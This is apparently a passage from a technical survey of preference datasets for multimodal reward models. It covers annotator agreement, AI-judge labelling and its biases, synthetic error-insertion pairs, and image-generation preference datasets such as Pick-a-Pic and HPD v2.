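Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, built a dataset called BeaverTails-V with separate helpfulness and safety preferences for each pair of answers. They searched the web for images in 20 categories of harm, and a vision-language model wrote eight prompts for each image. For each of 32,000 prompts, they picked one answer at random from several models' answers and paired it with the answer whose text was least similar to it.

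Each answer also has a safety grade from −3 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, and a refusal with a warning and helpful guidance gets 2 or 3. Each image has a severity grade too. For example, skateboarding in a public park counts as minor, and jumping off a cliff without safety gear counts as severe. Ji and colleagues introduced graded labels because annotators tended to focus on different parts of an image and disagree about whether it was safe.

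It is not clear that people made the preference labels in BeaverTails-V. The dataset paper's title refers to human feedback, and the paper credits experts with labelling the images, but its account of the labelling does not say who compared the answers. It does state that GPT-4o matches human annotators, but the 2023 study it cites predates GPT-4o. *SGM* (2025), which reuses images from the dataset, describes the preferences as human. Without clearer evidence, it is safer not to count the dataset as a record of human judgement.

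The safety preferences were harder to learn. After training on 5,000 pairs, the helpfulness model picked the preferred answer 82.2% of the time and the safety model 54.5%. The safety model reached 76.6% with 10,000 pairs. With 30,000, the helpfulness model reached 86.3% and the safety model 80.4%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of safety, but the safety model's low score at 5,000 pairs could also be the result of a failed training run. A builder who spends equally on the two kinds of label may still end up with a weaker safety model.

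Separate labels for helpfulness and safety also make the trade-off between them visible in training. GPT-4o compared trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the original model on questions from BeaverTails-V. A version trained by DPO on helpfulness alone won only 23.5% of the safety comparisons. A version trained to raise its helpfulness score while keeping a measure of harm below a limit won 57.9% on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning on safety alone reached 95.7% on safety, so training for both qualities sacrificed a good deal of safety for helpfulness.

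### Measuring disagreement

*Learning What Matters* (2026) combines seven preference datasets and describes human-made or human-checked labels as more faithful than AI labels. How true this is depends partly on whether different people would give the same label.

The simplest measure is the percentage of pairs on which two annotators agree, but some of that agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

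κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of pairs. If each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.6. If each instead picks the first answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The same 80% then gives a κ of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, and weighted versions count a mild disagreement as less serious than a complete reversal. For full rankings, researchers can use Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same order. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it to check that four specialists in data visualisation agree before using their shared ranking as a standard for AI judges.

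Annotators appear to agree less often when a task includes an image. In *Align Anything*, Ji and colleagues gave 100 pairs from each kind of task to ten annotators. Agreement was 73.2% for text questions with text answers and 62.5% for questions about images. With written feedback, agreement on image questions rose to 70.5%, while agreement on text questions barely changed. The feedback may have drawn attention to details that annotators had missed. It may also have led them towards the same verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct.

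Agreement also depends on how the task treats close cases. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of generated images. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties included as a third label, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49, which is usually considered moderate. Dropping ties removes many of the hardest cases and makes the labels look more reliable.

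Annotators agree more often when the task has a correct answer. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes a test with 900 pairs of images. In each pair, one image matched the prompt and the other showed a more stereotypical scene that didn't match it. The average weighted kappa between annotators was 0.68, but it ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 depending on which two annotators were compared.

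*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two text datasets of general requests, many from real users. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

| What people compared | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to text questions | 73.2% | *Align Anything*, Ji and colleagues |
| Answers to questions about images | 62.5% | *Align Anything*, Ji and colleagues |
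| Generated images | 83.8% without ties; Fleiss' κ 0.49 with ties | *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* |
| Generated images, one correct by design | weighted κ 0.68 | *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* |
| Answers to general text requests | weighted κ 0.27 and 0.39 | *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues |

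The studies use different tasks, options and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. The comparison within *Align Anything* is the most direct evidence that images lower agreement, and it uses 100 pairs per task.

### Mistake or difference in taste?

Suppose every pair has one right label and every disagreement is a mistake. If each annotator independently finds the right label with probability p, two of them agree with probability

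p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 62.5% then implies that p is 75%, so one label in four is wrong. A majority vote among three such annotators would be right 84% of the time, and among five, 90%. Builders could improve accuracy by collecting more labels per pair and by screening out careless annotators. *Reward Lightning* mixed in 5% hidden test pairs and discarded the data of anyone who failed them.

If people want different things, extra votes only give a better estimate of what the majority wants. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs where annotators preferred opposite answers, excluding those where nobody felt strongly. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then examined samples by hand and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

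The most common cause of disagreement was answer length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Other causes were formatting, personal taste in creative writing, and vague requests for which the two answers reflected different interpretations. Factual errors and other faults in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual preference, not to annotators' mistakes.

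Reward models trained in the usual way tended to miss disagreement between annotators. One model, trained to predict average helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers in a HelpSteer2 pair 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed. The gap was still 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained against such a model would learn to favor one group's preferred answer almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

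These results come from text alone, and disagreements about images may include more mistakes. For example, an annotator can easily miss an "open" sign in a crowded photograph. Annotators can also disagree about whether a caption should mention the sign, which depends on what the user wants. A single vote mixes these two kinds of disagreement, but separate labels can help distinguish them. If annotators disagree about faithfulness, a reviewer can ask them to mark the false words and check those against the picture. If they agree on the facts but still choose different answers, they more likely differ in taste or in how they understood the question.

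High agreement can also mislead, because annotators with similar backgrounds may agree only because they share a taste that many users do not. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the 45 annotators for *Align Anything* were not diverse enough to represent people in general.

Builders can study disagreement between annotators only if they keep each person's label. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels, and HelpSteer2 also left out examples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues needed help from the datasets' creators to publish the individual judgements.

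## Getting labels without human annotators

More than 50 people worked for two months on MM-RLHF's 30,000 questions. Dataset builders who want hundreds of thousands of labels usually do without human annotators. They either ask a model to judge the answers or create each pair of answers so that they know in advance which is better, for example by inserting an error into a good one. Both methods are cheap, but a reward model trained on the resulting labels can learn patterns that have little to do with what people prefer.

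### VLFeedback: ratings from GPT-4V

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model from 2023, to rate models' answers. The researchers collected 82,400 questions and instructions about 67,000 images, and at least four models from a pool of twelve answered each prompt. GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and explained its ratings. For training, the researchers averaged the three ratings, marked the answer with the higher average in each pair as preferred, and discarded ties. The dataset has 399,400 pairs.

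One request to GPT-4V covered four answers and all three qualities and cost about 0.4 cents. At that price, labelling the whole dataset would cost about $330. The paper puts this at 1/45 the cost of human labels, but its table lists LLaVA-RLHF at 50 cents per sample, which would make the ratio 1/125.

On 200 randomly chosen pairs, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On another 200 pairs, based on requests meant to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4V agreed with the annotators 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69% of the time. Samples of this size have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so GPT-4V could have been somewhat better or worse than a typical annotator.

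GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models, and it gave its own answers an average rating of 4.70 out of 5, against 3.95 for the runner-up. It probably was the strongest model in the pool. Even so, a reward model could predict many of the labels by recognising GPT-4V's writing.

Li and colleagues tested whether the ratings contained information beyond which model wrote each answer. They trained one copy of Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on the rated pairs, and another on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer always won. Training on the rated pairs raised the model's score on a visual perception test from 1,439 to 1,540, while always preferring GPT-4V's answer lowered it to 1,210 and always preferring the longest answer lowered it to 1,334. The ratings evidently contained information that neither authorship nor length provided.

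### RLAIF-V: checking one claim at a time

Few research groups could inspect or reproduce a proprietary judge, and openly available models were poor at rating whole answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, gave the open models an easier task:

1. The model in training answers the same question several times, with different random seeds.
2. A language model extracts the factual claims from each answer, such as "The clock reads around 11:20."
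3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, and an open vision-language model answers it while looking at the image.
4. The answer loses a point for every claim to which "no" is more probable than "yes". In each pair, the answer with fewer lost points is the chosen one.

Human evaluators accepted 96.7% of the pairs when the open model rated claims, compared with 66.7% when it rated whole answers. Before training, 54.5% of the policy's image descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the image. Training on pairs from claim ratings cut this rate to 20.6%, while training on pairs from whole-answer ratings cut it only to 53.1%.

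The same evaluators accepted 92.3% of VLFeedback's pairs, compared with the 76% agreement reported in the VLFeedback paper. The figures differ at least partly because Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct if the chosen answer was better than the rejected one or tied with it.

Counting errors also gives no credit for useful content, so an answer with ten true claims and one false one loses to a vague answer with two true claims. The researchers removed pairs until chosen and rejected answers differed in length by less than a word on average. This keeps shorter answers from being favored for their length, but it doesn't reward the more informative of two accurate answers.

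### Where AI judges go wrong

Later work found three main faults in labels of this kind. One is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. GPT-4o-mini's collapse on MMRB when the answer order changed is an extreme case. Shuffling the answers prevents the bias from always favouring the same model, but some labels will still be wrong. If a judge decides 20% of its pairs by position alone, about half of those labels will be wrong even after shuffling, or 10% of the total.

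The order of answers can also distort tests of judges. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, the published results for the judge R1-Reward came from a test that always put the better answer first. In a new evaluation, its accuracy on one benchmark was 50.8%, although part of the shortfall came from verdicts that trailed off into repetition. It is unclear how common position bias is among multimodal judges, because most measurements cover text-only judges or, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) notes, narrow areas such as charts.

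The second fault appears when the judge cannot answer the question itself. A judge that misreads a chart can only go by how plausible each answer sounds. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges overrate answers that are coherent but contradict the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) similarly reports that judges rely on the text and overvalue answers that contain more information.

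The third is style. If the better answers mostly come from the same few models, as in MM-RLHF, a reward model can predict the label from writing style, whether a person or a model judged the answers. For much of their new data, Zang and colleagues used existing reference answers as the chosen ones and took every rejected answer from a single model. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite chosen answers that scored poorly or only slightly above the rejected ones, which made GPT-4o's style a sign of the chosen answer.

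In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues removed the images from datasets including VLFeedback. Their reward model still predicted 85.4% of VLFeedback's labels, against 87.1% with images. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers lowered text-only accuracy only slightly, so the model was mostly relying on something subtler than length. Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in their own pairs with answers that people had corrected by hand. The new answers were more accurate, but the trained model's hallucination rate was 25.7% instead of 10.1%. The researchers suspect that the policy learned superficial differences between the corrected and rejected answers.

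Judges may also favour particular styles. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro tend to overrate their own image captions, and that LLaVA-1.5 favours captions from other LLaVA models. Combining several judges reduced the bias. When one model both writes and judges answers, as GPT-4V does in VLFeedback, builders therefore cannot assume that its high ratings of its own answers are accurate.

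### DT2IT-MRM: a pipeline against these faults

*DT2IT-MRM*, from April 2026, addresses all three faults in one process, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

1. **Collect questions that have reference answers.** They come from existing training sets and cover visual understanding, mathematics and science, and safety.

2. **Take all candidate answers from one model.** For each question, the pipeline picks one of six models at random and samples several answers from it. The chosen and rejected answers then have much the same style.

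3. **Score the answers together.** GPT-5.2 sees all of them along with the reference answer. It first writes its own answer and sets a weight for each of six criteria: accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language, creativity and ethics. It then gives each answer 0 to 10 on every criterion, and the weighted average is the answer's score. The instructions warn that the reference answer may contain mistakes.

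4. **Add contrast where it is missing.** If all the answers are good, the same model answers again from a copy of the image with added noise, which produces a weaker answer in the same style. If all are poor, a proprietary model that can see the reference answer writes a better one.

5. **Score each answer alone.** GPT-5.2 repeats the scoring with one answer at a time, so position cannot affect the result. A pair survives only if both rounds rank it the same way.

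For example, the pipeline drops a pair if GPT-5.2 scores answer A higher than answer B when it scores them together (8.2 to 7.1) but lower when it scores them separately (7.5 to 7.8).

The fourth step brings back some of the style problem because, when all the answers are poor, the new chosen answer usually comes from a different model than the rejected ones. The pipeline varies the proprietary model so that the chosen answers don't all share one style, but a reward model could still learn that answers from proprietary models tend to be preferred.

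This process produced 337,000 pairs. Another 133,000 came from people's existing votes between two generated images. For these pairs, the reward model receives both images and the caption they were meant to match. The two "answers" are statements such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2", only one of which agrees with the vote.

### Cleaning the older datasets

The remaining data came from five public datasets: RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, WildVision and MM-RLHF. Several existing reward models first scored every pair. The pipeline then took the pairs where the models, on balance, scored the rejected answer higher, ranked them by how strongly the scores contradicted the labels, and swapped the labels in the top half.

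The new reward model, trained on the first 470,000 pairs, then checked each label. If it disagreed, several vision-language models voted, each judging the pair twice, once with the answers in each order. The pipeline discarded ties. A reward model trained on the enlarged dataset rechecked everything, and the researchers trained the reward model once more on the result. They did this in two rounds, first with RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback and then with the other two datasets, and ended with 929,000 pairs.

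The table shows how often reward models trained at each stage picked the better answer on three benchmarks. The last column pools all 6,128 test pairs, 4,711 of which are from Multimodal RewardBench.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored together | 355,000 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| With contrast added | 405,000 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
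| With separate scoring as a check | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| With votes on generated images | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
| With the older datasets, uncleaned | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| With the older datasets, cleaned | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

Separate scoring removed 17% of the pairs and still raised accuracy by 1.8 points, so many of the removed labels were probably wrong or arbitrary. Adding the uncleaned datasets doubled the data and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Cleaning shrank the total by only 13,000 pairs but more than reversed the loss, which suggests that most of the benefit came from changing labels rather than deleting them. Even after cleaning, the extra data raised accuracy by only 1.1 points over the 470,000 pairs alone.

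The ablations do not isolate the two most distinctive choices, the single source of candidates and the reference answer for the judge. The nearest evidence is a comparison with other datasets at equal size:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Accuracy | Accuracy with as many DT2IT-MRM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | People | 50,000 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| RLAIF-V | Open models checking claims | 83,000 | 73.2 | 78.5 |
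| VLFeedback | GPT-4V | 317,000 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| MMPR v1.2 | Mostly checks of the final result | 337,000 | 65.9 | 78.7 |

The pipeline's pairs did better each time, but the pipeline also used a much newer judge and newer models to write the answers. The number of pairs mattered little, since 50,000 did almost as well as 337,000. The result also depends on the test, since on MM-RLHF's own benchmark its human labels scored 94.7% and the pipeline's pairs scored 77.1%.

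In the cleaning stage, the pipeline overrides human judgements from WildVision and MM-RLHF when enough models disagree with them. This corrects careless votes, but it also erases human preferences that the models do not share.

### Making the pair instead of judging it

If a dataset builder inserts a false detail into a good answer, no judge has to decide which version is better. POVID contains about 17,000 such pairs. For questions with a definite result, a program can label answers as right or wrong. Zang and colleagues did this for mathematics and for instructions where a program can check whether the answer complies.

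A correct result does not guarantee sound reasoning. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 70% right, and sorting by result labels all of those answers as good, even though one in seven is a lucky guess with faulty reasoning. The check also misses differences that people would notice. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two answers find the same area for part of a circle, one through a clear derivation and the other after much rambling, and sorting by result would treat them as equals.

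Inserting errors into answers has a different weakness. The edits leave traces, and a reward model may learn to spot those instead of checking the image. The main evidence is the reward model trained on POVID, which learned such a shortcut and then failed on other datasets.

### Changing one fact in a caption

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li and colleagues tried to make edits that leave fewer traces. They started with human-written captions of web images. In most pairs, a simple program changed words describing colour, number, size or position, for example turning "a red fence" into "a blue fence". The original is the chosen answer and the altered copy is the rejected one. Both have the same author, style and length, and no model writes anything. The program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

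In about a third of the pairs, the program made larger changes. It joined the beginning of one caption to the end of another, shuffled and dropped sentences, or substituted the caption of a different image. A model trained only on pairs with substituted captions reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained model. It could succeed in training by matching the caption's topic to the image, without checking any details.

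Some original captions contain mistakes, so the chosen answer is not always the true one. The paper shows why the method can tolerate this. Suppose that a share η of the captions is right, and that each edit turns a right caption into a wrong one and the reverse. If Δ is the score of the right version minus that of the wrong one, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

η × ln(1 + exp(−Δ)) + (1 − η) × ln(1 + exp(Δ))

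This is lowest at Δ = ln(η / (1 − η)). If 90% of captions are right, the right version ends up 2.2 points ahead, and it stays ahead as long as more than half are right. Real edits fit this formula less well, since changing a wrong colour usually produces another wrong colour.

The researchers also directly tested the objection about editing. They made altered copies of model-written captions, some with a planted error and some that were still true. Their smallest reward model scored the original above the false copy at least 93% of the time, but above the true copy only 51% of the time. A model that only detected editing would have preferred the original in both cases. The result is less clear for a larger version, which scored the true copy above the original 71% of the time, and the paper does not explain why.

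One reward model was trained on pairs of captions in which a person wrote the chosen caption and a model wrote the rejected one. It agreed with only 36% of the labels in Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It had learned to tell human writing from machine writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote both answers.

### The comparison with RLAIF-V

Li and colleagues then compared their edits with RLAIF-V's pairs, using 15,000 of each. They froze a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters and trained only a scoring layer of 2,048 numbers on its internal features. In one further run, they also trained the language model. The Multimodal RewardBench column covers the five categories they considered informative. The last column leaves out the 326 test pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V's training data.

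| Training pairs | Trained part | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word edits | Scoring layer | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V | Scoring layer | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Language model and scoring layer | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

With the model frozen, the one-word edits led by 3 points on the first benchmark and 5 on the second, even though they came from a program with no knowledge of the images and the competing labels came from a 34-billion-parameter judge. The comparison was not fully equal, because the captions were more than twice as long as RLAIF-V's answers, so the edits supplied more text per pair. Each result also comes from a single training run.

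The frozen model also seems to have learned very little from RLAIF-V. It correctly predicted only 55% of held-out RLAIF-V labels, compared with 82% for the one-word edits. When the language model was trained too, RLAIF-V's pairs produced better results than the edits on Multimodal RewardBench. The experiment therefore shows that edits suit a very small scorer, but not which pairs are better for a reward model trained in full.

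Matching the lengths of the two captions did not remove length as a shortcut. In one category of test pairs, the 2-billion-parameter version gave longer answers lower scores, while the 8-billion-parameter version gave them higher scores. The training loss also compares captions of different images, which do differ in length. Benchmark accuracy poorly predicted how well these models select answers in use, which is a problem for the testing stage.

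Deliberately adding errors to captions can train a reward model to recognise only the kinds of errors the builder knows how to introduce. Changing a colour makes a caption worse for nearly everyone, but edits like this provide no information about whether a user wanted one sentence or five.

### When AI labels match human ones

How far an AI judge agrees with the people or answer keys behind a benchmark depends heavily on the kind of question. *DT2IT-MRM* gives results for GPT-5.2, judging without reference answers:

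| Kind of pair | Benchmark | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what an image shows | Multimodal RewardBench | 85.9% |
| Mathematics | Multimodal RewardBench | 78.2% |
| Knowledge | Multimodal RewardBench | 77.5% |
| Hallucination | VL-RewardBench | 71.8% |
| Correctness of general answers | Multimodal RewardBench | 60.7% |
| General preference | Multimodal RewardBench | 57.5% |
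| General requests | VL-RewardBench | 52.5% |

GPT-5.2 was a useful judge when answers could be right or wrong, but it did barely better than chance when the choice was a matter of preference. The model dates from December 2025, and newer ones may do better. Part of the gap may also come from disagreement among the human annotators, since no judge can match labels that contradict each other.

Other evidence on preference is more favourable to AI labels. In 2026 tests by Yu and colleagues, proprietary models matched VisionArena's votes about as often as human experts did. VL-RewardBench is deliberately difficult, whereas voters on a public site often compare answers of clearly different quality. AI labels may be adequate for those pairs but unreliable when the answers are close in quality.

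Labelling conditions also matter, and an AI judge given help can evidently produce labels that are better than its unaided judgments. GPT-5.2 supplied most of the new labels for DT2IT-MRM, yet the final reward model reached 80.5% across the three benchmarks, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5.2 itself. When labelling, GPT-5.2 had a reference answer and had to reach the same ranking twice, and the cleaning stage then added other judges.

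Human and AI labels are not interchangeable, even when their agreement rates are equal. A majority vote can remove annotators' independent mistakes, but a model biased toward confident, detailed answers will repeat that bias each time it labels, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same bias. To find such errors, a builder has to compare AI and human labels separately for long and short answers, for different source models and for each type of question.

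Safety labels need particular care because unsafe answers are rare. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers rated 400 answers to potentially harmful requests with images. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.68, compared with 0.81 for text-only versions of the requests. Giving AI judges a reference answer brought their ratings closer to the human ones, but they still had limited ability to find unsafe answers.

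Overall agreement can hide this failure. Only about 11% of the answers to requests with images were unsafe, so a judge that called every answer safe would be right about 89% of the time but would never produce the "unsafe" labels that safety training needs. Noe and colleagues report recall, the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches. Builders who rely on AI safety labels need to measure recall on a sample that people have checked.

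## Collecting preferences when the answer is an image

Annotators can count the horses in a photograph to check an answer about how many there are, but countless pictures would satisfy a request for two horses at sunset. To compare the pictures, annotators have to weigh how well each one fits the request, how well made it is and how much they like it. They may have to choose between an image of a single beautiful horse and an image of two horses, one of them with five legs. Their choice depends on their instructions and on whether they know what the user had in mind.

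Researchers collected the best-known datasets of such choices in 2023, mostly with image generators that are now outdated. Some of these datasets are still in use. For example, *FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to fast image generators, uses both Pick-a-Pic and the Human Preference Dataset.

### Choices by the person who asked

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a public web app for generating images (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023). A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. In trials, this design produced more engagement and better agreement than showing four images or forbidding ties.

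By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgements on 66,798 prompts. That is about 150 judgements per user, compared with two in VisionArena, and the data include anonymous user identifiers. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could therefore fit personal reward models for the 631 most active users and test each on 50 held-out choices.

The loop also makes the data repetitive. The winning image stays on screen, so consecutive pairs often share an image. The version used for the paper's experiments has 583,747 training pairs. In that version, prompts that appear more than 50 times make up under 5% of the distinct prompts but 35% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight in training to compensate.

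Their reward model, PickScore, builds on CLIP. It turns the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, and its score measures how well they match. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that a tie counts as half a win for each image:

loss for a tie = −½ ln P(first preferred) − ½ ln P(second preferred)

The loss for a tie is lowest when the two images' scores are equal, so ties still provide a training signal. However, a tie does not show whether both images were good or both were bad.

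The researchers also asked outsiders to guess the users' choices. These outsiders were friends and colleagues of the team, though the paper calls them experts. A correct guess earned one point, and a guess earned half a point if either it or the user's label, but not both, was a tie. The outsiders scored 68.0%, PickScore 70.5% and random guessing 56.8%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but with 500 test pairs, its 2.5-point lead could be chance.

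The outsiders did only 11 points better than random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues point out that the outsiders did not know the user's context, idea or motivation. Some of the users' choices were probably close or careless, so missing context may not fully explain the result.

### Paid annotators and their rules

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional company to judge images made from prompts in DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' requests. Annotators first flagged unclear or harmful prompts. They then rated each image from 1 to 7 for fit to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and marked problems such as distorted bodies. Finally, they ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. Two months of work produced 136,892 comparison pairs from 8,878 prompts.

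When criteria conflicted, the instructions told annotators to put fidelity and harmlessness above fit to the prompt in most cases. Annotators could still prefer an image that matched the prompt clearly better if it was only slightly worse in other respects and had no fault in a sensitive area, such as a malformed body.

The first Human Preference Dataset (HPD) contains 25,000 choices made by users of the chat platform Discord. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes the second version, HPD v2, for which 57 hired contract workers compared images from nine generators, along with some real photographs. The workers' instructions put appearance even more firmly ahead of fit to the prompt, which was to decide the choice only when two images were about equally attractive. In one example, the prompt is "A cat with two horns on its head." The preferred image gives the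 cat elf ears instead of horns, because the alternative is blurry and malformed, though the person who wanted horns might have rejected both.

Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts, because many contained contradictory style words or the names of fashionable artists and websites. A request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting became "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis". The new wording makes the images easier to judge, but no annotator assessed whether an image had the style requested in the original prompt.

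The dataset's 798,090 pairwise choices come from about 111,500 rankings, most of which cover four images, so many of the pairs share an image. The test set has 400 groups of nine or ten images, and ten people ranked each group.

A third version, described in *HPSv3* (2025), adds images from newer generators, high-quality photographs and choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney. According to the paper's supplement, *HPSv3* uses 1,088,274 images in all.

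### Sixty-one questions about one picture

An overall ranking does not show why annotators preferred one image to another. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided the judgement of an image into 61 yes-or-no questions about composition, quality, fidelity, safety and fit to the prompt. Annotators answered these questions for 48,000 images, many from the three 2023 datasets, and gave about 3 million answers in total.

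The researchers trained a vision-language model to answer the questions, then added up its answers:

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + w₆₁ × a₆₁

Each a is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and each w is a weight learned from human choices between images. Suppose two images differ on only two questions. One has finer details, with a weight of 0.5, and the other has better lighting, with a weight of 0.2. The first image scores 0.3 higher, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 57% chance of being preferred.

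Anyone can inspect these weights, and a builder could change them for a particular product, such as one where fit to the prompt matters more than lighting. But the weights came from 44,000 pairs in HPD v2 and ImageReward, so they reflect the priorities in those datasets' instructions. They are also the same for every user and prompt.

The table compares the four datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Who judged | Agreement between people | Accuracy of the reward model |
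|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues | 583,747 training pairs | People who wrote the prompts | Outsiders scored 68.0% with half points for ties | 70.5% on the same measure |
| ImageReward, Xu and colleagues | 136,892 pairs | Paid annotators | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| HPD v2, Wu and colleagues | 798,090 pairs | Paid annotators | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| VisionReward, Xu and colleagues | 3 million answers about 48,000 images | Paid annotators | 89.3% on yes-or-no questions | 81.7% on HPD v2 |

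HPD v2 has higher agreement than ImageReward largely because many of its comparisons are easy. Agreement ranged from 62% to 93% depending on which two generators had made the images, and was lowest where their quality was similar. ImageReward's test pairs all came from versions of one generator, Stable Diffusion. HPS v2, the reward model trained on HPD v2, predicted 83.3% of the choices in its own test set but only 65.7% in ImageReward's. The 83.3% may also be slightly inflated, because Wu and colleagues used that test set to choose their training settings.

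VisionReward's 89.3% is for a different task, and chance agreement may account for much of it. The researchers had to rebalance the "yes" and "no" answers before training, which suggests many questions nearly always got the same answer.

In VisionReward's own test, which is harder, Xu and colleagues generated 500 pairs of images with a single newer model, SDXL, and left out ties. VisionReward picked the preferred image 59.5% of the time, PickScore 57.6% and HPS v2 55.6%. With 500 pairs, these scores are too close to rank the models reliably. Scoring an image through separate questions makes the score easier to explain, but this test gives little evidence that it makes the score more accurate.

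### One reward model for both kinds of answer

Judging whether a generated image shows two horses takes much the same skill as checking a caption that mentions two horses. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, therefore trained one model, UnifiedReward, for both tasks. They combined existing datasets into about 236,000 examples, of which roughly 69,000 concern generated images, 50,000 text answers about images, and the rest videos. The model outputs its judgment as text, such as a score or a statement that one image is better than another.

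The paper describes the collection as human preference data, but the examples about text answers come from LLaVA-Critic. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, proprietary models produced LLaVA-Critic's labels.

On GenAI-Bench, a test with generated images, training on generated images raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.0%. Adding text answers raised it to 65.9%, and adding videos as well raised it to 70.9%. On VL-RewardBench, which tests judgements of text, training on text answers alone raised accuracy from 29.6% to 47.4%. Adding generated images raised it to 50.4%, and adding videos as well raised it to 66.1%.

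Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks help each other. Training the single-task models for as many steps as UnifiedReward improved them by only about one or two points, so longer training does not explain the gains. But those models were trained on the same examples repeatedly, while UnifiedReward was trained on new ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from different tasks and how much from more data. Before training, the model also scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on VL-RewardBench, so part of its improvement may have come from correcting a systematic error.

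Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, added a criterion to the input, such as a preference for muted colours. The same pair of images can then have opposite labels under different criteria. The loss is the usual one, with the criterion included in both scores:

loss = −ln σ(r(criterion, prompt, chosen) − r(criterion, prompt, rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The training data contain 248,000 ordinary pairs and 69,000 with criteria. These criteria came from GPT-4o rather than from users. Given an existing pair, GPT-4o generated a preference that would favour one of the two answers, and three other models checked the label. For the test set, three doctoral students wrote the criteria and chose the winners.

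The table shows the accuracy of the scalar reward model after different kinds of training. Each test example has a stated criterion, and the model can also predict a tie.

| Training data | Text answers about images | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.4 | 39.3 |
| Text answers about images | 59.6 | 41.5 | 56.3 |
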